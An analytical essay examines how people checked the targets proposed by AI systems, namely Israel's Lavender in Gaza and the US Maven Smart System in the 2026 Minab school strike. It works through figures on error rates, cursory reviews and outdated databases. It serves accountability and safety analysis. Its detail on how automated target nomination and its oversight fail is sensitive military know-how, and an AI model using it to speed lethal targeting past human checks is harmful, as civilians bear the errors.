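According to the officers, Lavender learned the traits of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone who scored above a chosen threshold became a potential target. At the peak, this produced about 37,000 names.

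About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's nominations and found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then approved Lavender for wide use. From that point, the sources said, officers did not have to find out why the machine had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

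For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was for an officer to make sure the target was male. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. Telling a man's voice from a woman's did not take long. He felt he had "zero added value as a human." The strike still depended on a separate estimate of civilian harm.

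The sources disagree about how long this lasted. One officer said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two of the war, which would mean this bombing ended around the time the army approved the thinner check. Another said the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked only after Israeli brigades entered Gaza, some weeks into the war. These accounts are not enough to work out how many people the army attacked on the basis of a 20-second check.

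Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior fighter, so analysts should save their effort for senior commanders. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair reason to let a machine propose the names, but not to drop the review, because a grieving soldier who can only reject names cannot add an innocent person to the list.

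### What the 90% figure covers

The staff drew their sample from Lavender's nominations, so 90% accuracy means a false nomination share of about 10%, the same as that of the classifier in the earlier examples. The sample was large enough for a rough estimate. If it contained 300 names, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 3.4 percentage points.

It is less clear what the staff counted as a correct nomination. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting Israel, so a person could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who worked with the data science team said Lavender's training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct nominations.

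The threshold also changed. B. said that officers attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative at times added many police officers and civil defense workers. Suppose that 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them are wrongly nominated. If a lower threshold adds 5,000 people, 40% of them wrongly nominated, the list contains 3,000 wrong names out of 15,000, or 20%. The error rate measured in a sample of the original list no longer applies.

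According to B., most of the mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the army then bombed that person at home. A sample check of affiliation could easily miss this, since Lavender might have identified the militant correctly while the army tracked somebody else. If 10% of nominations name the wrong person, and 5% of the rest lead the army to a phone that someone else is carrying, 14.5% of engagements have the wrong target before any human check.

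### The Israeli military's account

+972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." Its directives require analysts to independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

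UPI (2024) found this distinction unclear because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of purported members would be a list of potential targets. The distinction matters if analysts follow the directives, because they would then investigate a person listed in the database rather than treat the listing as conclusive.

The IDF (2024) set out the procedure in a longer statement of June 2024, which it has since updated. A trained analyst identifies the target, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal, operational and humanitarian factors. Each strike needs its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The tools can never be the sole basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate they are."

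The IDF also argues that the tools reduce mistakes by showing the analyst more of the relevant intelligence. This is plausible, since an analyst who can see at once that a phone changed hands last month may avoid an error they would have made when searching through separate files.

On this account, the IDF gives no weight to the machine's accuracy, and an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander all review a name before a strike. But the IDF does not say how often any of them rejects one. Its statement also leaves unclear how independent the analyst's examination is. For Habsora, a related tool that suggests buildings and other objects, analysts check a suggestion against its underlying sources and consult additional sources "to the extent" they are relevant. An analyst could comply by rereading the same outdated phone record that caused the software's error.

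### What later reporting supports and disputes

The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that, according to three people, Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. This contradicts the IDF's denial that it uses such predictions. Analysts had been required to support a Lavender prediction with two pieces of intelligence from human sources, but two people said the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. Another said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. A soldier described poorly trained troops in the Gaza division who attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

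The Post's reporting also supports part of the Israeli account. Many analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and Habsora, which took between three minutes and five hours, compared with B.'s 20 seconds. An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. However, former officials said that senior commanders did not learn whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so they could not easily have looked harder at the algorithm's findings.

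Kingsley (2024) reported in the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that some units checked much more thoroughly than others, according to at least eight officers. The stricter units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

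Kingsley's description of Lavender is closer to the military's, since he calls it one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Six officers told him these databases sometimes contained outdated information. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

An analyst who looks at the evidence can catch a serious error. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a targeting system had flagged high school students as potential fighters. The only evidence against them was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which turned out to be an exam list with at least 1,000 names. The officer noticed the mistake, but worried that younger colleagues under pressure to find targets would miss it. An analyst who checked only the targets' sex would have approved every boy on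 the list for attack.

Together, the later reports make it likely that some units attacked people after a minimal check. They do not show that every unit did so, and neither newspaper's investigation provides a separate measurement of Lavender's accuracy. Ynetnews repeats the 90% figure, but from the same sources. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

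Casualty figures do not measure how often Lavender nominated the wrong person. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* draws on a separate intelligence database, and its percentage is the civilian share of deaths, not a rate of mistaken targeting. If a strike kills a correctly identified militant and ten of his civilian relatives, 91% of the dead are civilians, with no false nomination. Such a strike may still be unlawful because of the harm to the relatives, even though the nomination was right.

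### What a check on sex alone can catch

If the officer rejects every woman, approves every man, and never mistakes one for the other, the detection rate equals the share of false nominations who are women. As Wolf observed, this check cannot catch a civilian man.

Nobody has published the share of women among Lavender's false nominations, so the table uses two assumed shares for illustration. Both cases start with 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and assume that every correct nomination is a man.

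| Women among the 100 false nominations | Detection rate | Wrongly nominated men approved | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 5.3% |

An even split between women and men probably overstates the share of women among the false nominations. Lavender reportedly learned from the records of known militants, nearly all of them men, so the people it confused with militants would tend to be men too. The civilians the sources mention include police officers, civil defense workers and men who had inherited a militant's old phone. At least 82 of the 100 false nominations would have to be women for wrong engagements to fall to the 2% limit used earlier.

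The instruction to check only the person's sex matters more than the much-discussed 20 seconds. An officer who spent 20 minutes confirming that a person was male would catch no more errors than B. did. In the terms of the nuclear formula, every wrongly nominated man belongs to the share of errors that the checker cannot catch, so neither training nor rest would help.

Checking for a male voice takes almost no effort and will seldom reject a militant if the armed wings have no women. The voice is also new information if the classifier used only records of who called whom, so the check would pass a simple test of independence. It could reveal that a militant's wife now had his phone, but not that his brother had it. The check is worth doing, but it justifies very little credit toward the weapon's accuracy.

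### Credit in both directions

B. said that officers at first checked the machine's output for mistakes, but once they saw that it was right most of the time, they checked only that the target was a man. Yet in public, the military answers concern about the machine's errors by pointing to the human check. A commander from Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, told a 2023 audience that his staff ranked a similar system's results and set the threshold, but that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions."

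It can be reasonable to check an accurate machine less. If one nomination in 1,000 were wrong and each full review took an hour, analysts would spend about 1,000 hours for each error they had a chance to catch. They might save more lives by using that time to estimate civilian harm more carefully. The force avoids double counting if it recalculates the risk using the check that remains. For example, if 10% of nominations were false, split evenly between women and men, and the remaining check removed only the women, 5.3% of the approved targets would still be false, and someone would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

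The same credit is counted twice when the reassurance about the machine still relies on a review that the army has dropped. Suppose that full reviews catch 82% of false nominations, and a legal adviser is told that 2% of engagements will be wrong. Commanders then replace the full reviews with the check on sex because the machine is 90% accurate. If nobody corrects the 2% figure, the adviser is relying on reviews that analysts no longer do. The true share of wrong engagements is 5.3% or 9.1%, depending on which of the two assumptions in the table is used.

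The manual check of several hundred names doesn't justify the adviser's figure. The analysts were measuring the machine's accuracy, and their work could protect only the people in the sample. The check does suggest that analysts can recognize many wrong nominations when they look at the intelligence, since that is how they found that 10% were wrong.

Whether the Israeli military double counted depends on which account is right. If analysts examined every name independently, the military did not use the machine's accuracy to justify a less thorough check. If +972's sources are right, some officers knew that the remaining check would miss the machine's mistakes and accepted this as a statistical matter. Accepting a known error rate may be unlawful, but it is double counting only if somebody also subtracted the errors that a full review would have caught. Kingsley found that practice varied,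 so headquarters may have relied on its directive while some units relied on the 90% figure.

### Records that could settle the dispute

The military's logs could do much to show which account is correct. The most useful figure would be the number of men the analysts rejected. If analysts checked only that a target was male, as alleged, that number would be close to zero. If they examined 1,000 nominations independently and caught 82 of the 100 wrong ones, many of the rejected names should belong to men, and the files should give reasons, such as an outdated phone number or a member who had left.

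A low rejection rate for men would not prove that the check was cursory, because the machine may have made fewer mistakes than the sources claim. An independent team could test this by reviewing a random sample of approved names without knowing what the first analyst decided. The team would need the intelligence available before each strike and a definition of a lawful target that excludes civil defense workers.

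Records of the time spent on each decision would help mainly when that time was very short. Twenty seconds is too short to examine several sources, but a file can stay open for five hours without anyone reading it. The number of nominations is also not enough to show whether soldiers had time to examine each one. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked in the center that produced targets. If all of them had only reviewed names, for 12 hours a day, they could have spent about 80 minutes on each of 37,000 names within two weeks. They had other work, including targets from Habsora, so staffing records would show how much of that time was available.

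Investigators could use access logs to check what the analysts consulted. The Post reported that analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, and the system may have recorded how often they did. Investigators would also want to know whether the analyst opened a source that Lavender had not used, and whether the approving officer read anything beyond the analyst's summary. The military said that superiors would overrule anyone who relied on Lavender alone. If they did, there should be records of those decisions.

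All these figures need to be separated by unit and date. An average across the war could combine a unit that listened to hours of calls with one that checked only for a male voice, and it could hide how the weeks before the army tightened its rules differed from those after.

Evidence from after the strikes will be harder to find. Officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. The military said a panel was investigating hundreds of strikes. The panel's files would be direct evidence of the error rate if they recorded whether each intended target was a militant and whether the strike hit him.

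## Maven and the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab by mistake. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, had planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that can propose targets. People had reviewed the site several times over the years, but the military's target database still listed it as a naval facility. Much of the evidence about the attack is in a US military investigation that has not been released.

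### What Maven does

The US software company Palantir makes Maven, a program that combines more than 150 sources of data. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Maven can suggest targets and help staff compare ways of striking them. It also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to summarize documents.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers looking at the same images confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. This is the simplest form of operator confirmation, because the soldiers could see whether the images showed a tank.

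Other targets in Maven are buildings that analysts identified years earlier. Nobody has to recognize an object in a picture to put one on a strike list, but the person who approves it needs to know whether its record is still correct.

### Published accuracy figures

Bloomberg published the best-known figures for Maven's object recognition in February 2024, and Nordot repeats them. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an older figure from the first combat trials. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's later book about Maven, adds two more figures.

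| Date | Task and conditions | Maven | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Recognizing people, vehicles and types of building in drone video | About 80% | No figure |
| Published 2024 | Identifying a tank in various kinds of imagery | About 60% | 84% |
| Published 2024 | Identifying a tank in snow | 30% | No figure |
| Published 2026 | Models used in Afghanistan | 70% | No figure |
| Published 2026 | The same models in the Philippines, against green jungle | 30% | No figure |

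None of these figures is clearly a false nomination share. The 60% most likely means that Maven recognized 60 of every 100 tanks. If so, an operator who sees only Maven's nominations could not find the 40 it missed. The figure also would not show how often Maven mistook trucks for tanks, which is the kind of error an operator is supposed to catch.

The soldiers' 84% measures how well they identified tanks, not how often they rejected Maven's wrong nominations, so it is not a detection rate either. The Pentagon does not appear to have published either rate for the version it used in Iran. The figures do show how much accuracy can change with the surroundings. A classifier that reviewers approved after tests in Afghanistan would have been much less accurate when fielded in the Philippines.

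### The pace of the Iran campaign

US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first days of the war, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said the effort was nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, about 340 a day.

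Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models. If each target needed an hour of human review, 1,000 targets a day would occupy about 83 people on 12-hour shifts, and 5,000 would occupy more than 400. Planners could use the time Maven saves for such reviews, but Manson's impression was that the opposite was happening and that the military's ability to cross-check its targets was quietly eroding.

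The Minab site was probably a deliberate target, selected in advance from a list that the US had compiled over decades, according to former military leaders who spoke to Albergotti. Analysts had years to correct the record. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, officials involved in the internal investigation described its findings and said that the order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalize targets. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes in Maven.

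### How the school remained a target

In 2013 the school building stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school also had a website, and online maps labeled it as a school, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (The Week, 2026).

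A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

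The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence and the soccer pitch had appeared. Newer imagery would have helped, but a reviewer who knew what to look for might have noticed the school in the old pictures.

The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied outdated information, which Centcom used to create the coordinates for the strike. Planners entered the site into Maven with its old classification. Targets then go through steps that have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews.

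Target vetting, an optional step, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting them.

Pentagon specialists in preventing civilian harm might have provided another check. Their review had become routine in recent years but was not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from Centcom's team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve the team. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the target.

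Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds. The number of deaths is disputed:

- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 students, as DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reports.
- Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Cohen and colleagues.
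- Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave a total of at least 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026).

In March the US government had not confirmed any toll. *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that a journalist told Fox News all the figures came from sources linked to the Iranian government.

### Whether AI nominated the school

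No public official finding shows that AI nominated the school. The people involved in the investigation said only that, after planners entered the site into Maven, it "ultimately emerged" as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The recommendation may have come from the software or from planners using it. In either case, the site was already misclassified when planners entered it.

In March, Albergotti reported that his sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build the target lists. The officials who spoke about the investigation in September also cited outdated intelligence, but added that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. The two accounts are compatible, because people can create a wrong record and then trust software to detect the error.

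Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. These staff were therefore counting on a check that nobody had agreed to perform.

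The Minab strike is better evidence about the people and procedures that were supposed to catch a wrong target, whatever its origin, than about Maven's classifier. Software that recognized every tank perfectly could still have passed along a school that the database listed as a naval facility. The strike therefore should not be cited as a proven classifier error or used to estimate Maven's false nomination share.

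### Several reviews of one record

Several reviews of a target are a better safeguard than one when the reviewers can notice different things. But if they all compare the target with the same outdated record, they will all find that it matches.

Suppose a force has a list of 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong. Ten of the wrong targets have files with mistakes that a careful reader could find, such as coordinates that don't match the description. The other ten are former military buildings that civilians now use, and their files are consistent but out of date. Three people review every file, and each independently catches 90% of the visible mistakes.

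| Checks performed | Visible mistakes left | Outdated targets left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One person reads the file | 1 | 10 |
| Three people read the file | 0.01 | 10 |
| Three people read the file, and one check of new imagery catches 80% of changed buildings | Less than 0.01 | 2 |

If the force multiplies three miss rates of 10%, it will claim that only one wrong target in 1,000 gets through, but in this example half of the wrong targets do. A fourth reader would not catch any more of the outdated targets, while one person with a new photograph would remove most of them. Hospital staff had the same problem when they checked a radiation machine's printout against the wrong patient's chart, because both documents came from the same mistake.

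Nobody has published a list of what each reviewer of the Minab site looked at, so some may have consulted more than the database. But the reported failure fits this pattern. Albergotti's experts thought that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photos. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They can ask for software to compare images pixel by pixel if something seems odd, but a reviewer who saw nothing odd in the file would not have asked.

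The analyst's note from 2019 shows that a person did notice the change. A trial that asked analysts whether the site still looked like a naval facility would probably have counted this analyst as a success. The strike happened anyway because the note had no effect on the target list. When testers measure how often people catch wrong targets, they should count a catch only if it removes the target or stops the attack.

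Commanders also could not easily make up for the missing note. A commander approving a strike on a listed naval facility may ask sensible questions about its military value, the weapon and the timing, and get good answers to all of them, without learning that children were playing there. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon's original AI program for targeting, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, which suggests that fewer people could do it well.

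### The case for automated cross-checks

Minab can also support the opposite lesson, that the military used too little automation. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can process far more information than the people who missed the school. A closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. According to Reuters, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

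This is a good argument for having software compare every target with recent imagery and public maps, then send any that look like a school or a hospital to a person. Some targeting experts have proposed this, according to The Decoder. The comparison could catch the outdated targets in the example above, which another reading of the same file could not. It would also be easy to repeat on the morning of an attack, when a person with 1,000 targets to review could not search for each one.

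However, the check would have to use different information. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. If they checked only the old database, they would find a consistent record of a naval facility. They would have a much better chance of catching the error if they could also use the 2019 note or images of the painted walls.

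Automated checks also create work for people. Suppose software screens 1,000 targets, ten of which have become civilian buildings. If it flags eight of the ten and 5% of the other targets, reviewers receive about 58 warnings, of which about 50 are false alarms. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 29 hours, which several analysts could manage in a day. If commanders allow only one minute for each warning, reviewers may start dismissing them. An enemy could also label a base as a school on a public map, so the software should flag the target for closer review rather than remove it automatically.

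Nobody has published how many outdated targets the new functions catch. Testers could measure this by adding records of buildings known to have changed use to a practice target list, then comparing how many are caught by the software alone, by the reviewers alone, and by both together. They would need to repeat the test as the software changes, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer too much to such models because they produce fluent recommendations with precise coordinates.

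### Questions from Congress and the Pentagon's answers

In March 2026, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the Minab attack as a war crime. A useful answer about human verification would be a record of who checked the school, what they looked at and when.

The Pentagon has not given that answer publicly. Cooper said that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days. Hegseth's office referred questions about whether AI had a role in the school strike to Centcom, which declined to comment. A person may have made the final decision to fire at the building in Minab without learning that it was a school, and Cooper's statement would still be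 true of that strike.

Hegseth announced on March 13 that a general from outside Centcom would lead a formal investigation. By July, lawmakers were demanding that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, Reuters, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). At a September hearing, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

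United Nations investigators separately concluded that month that the US had not taken every feasible step to check the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence." The duty they describe closely matches the one in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. They also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Department of Defense declined to comment on their report.

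Officials said the US investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there was nothing to announce. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth again on October 8 about civilian casualties in Iran. A provision in the House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, so the deadline would have no effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished.

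An inspector general's review in May 2026 found that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws on civilian harm. One requires a working policy on civilian casualties, and the other requires the Pentagon to operate a center of expertise on protecting civilians. The review raised concern about whether the military can learn from strikes like the one in Minab.

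This loss also affects any claim about how well people check targets. A trial before a war can measure how many wrong targets reviewers catch, but the military has to investigate its strikes to find out how many they miss during the war. If nobody traces a civilian death back to an outdated record, the record may stay in the database, and the reviews that passed it will still count as successful.
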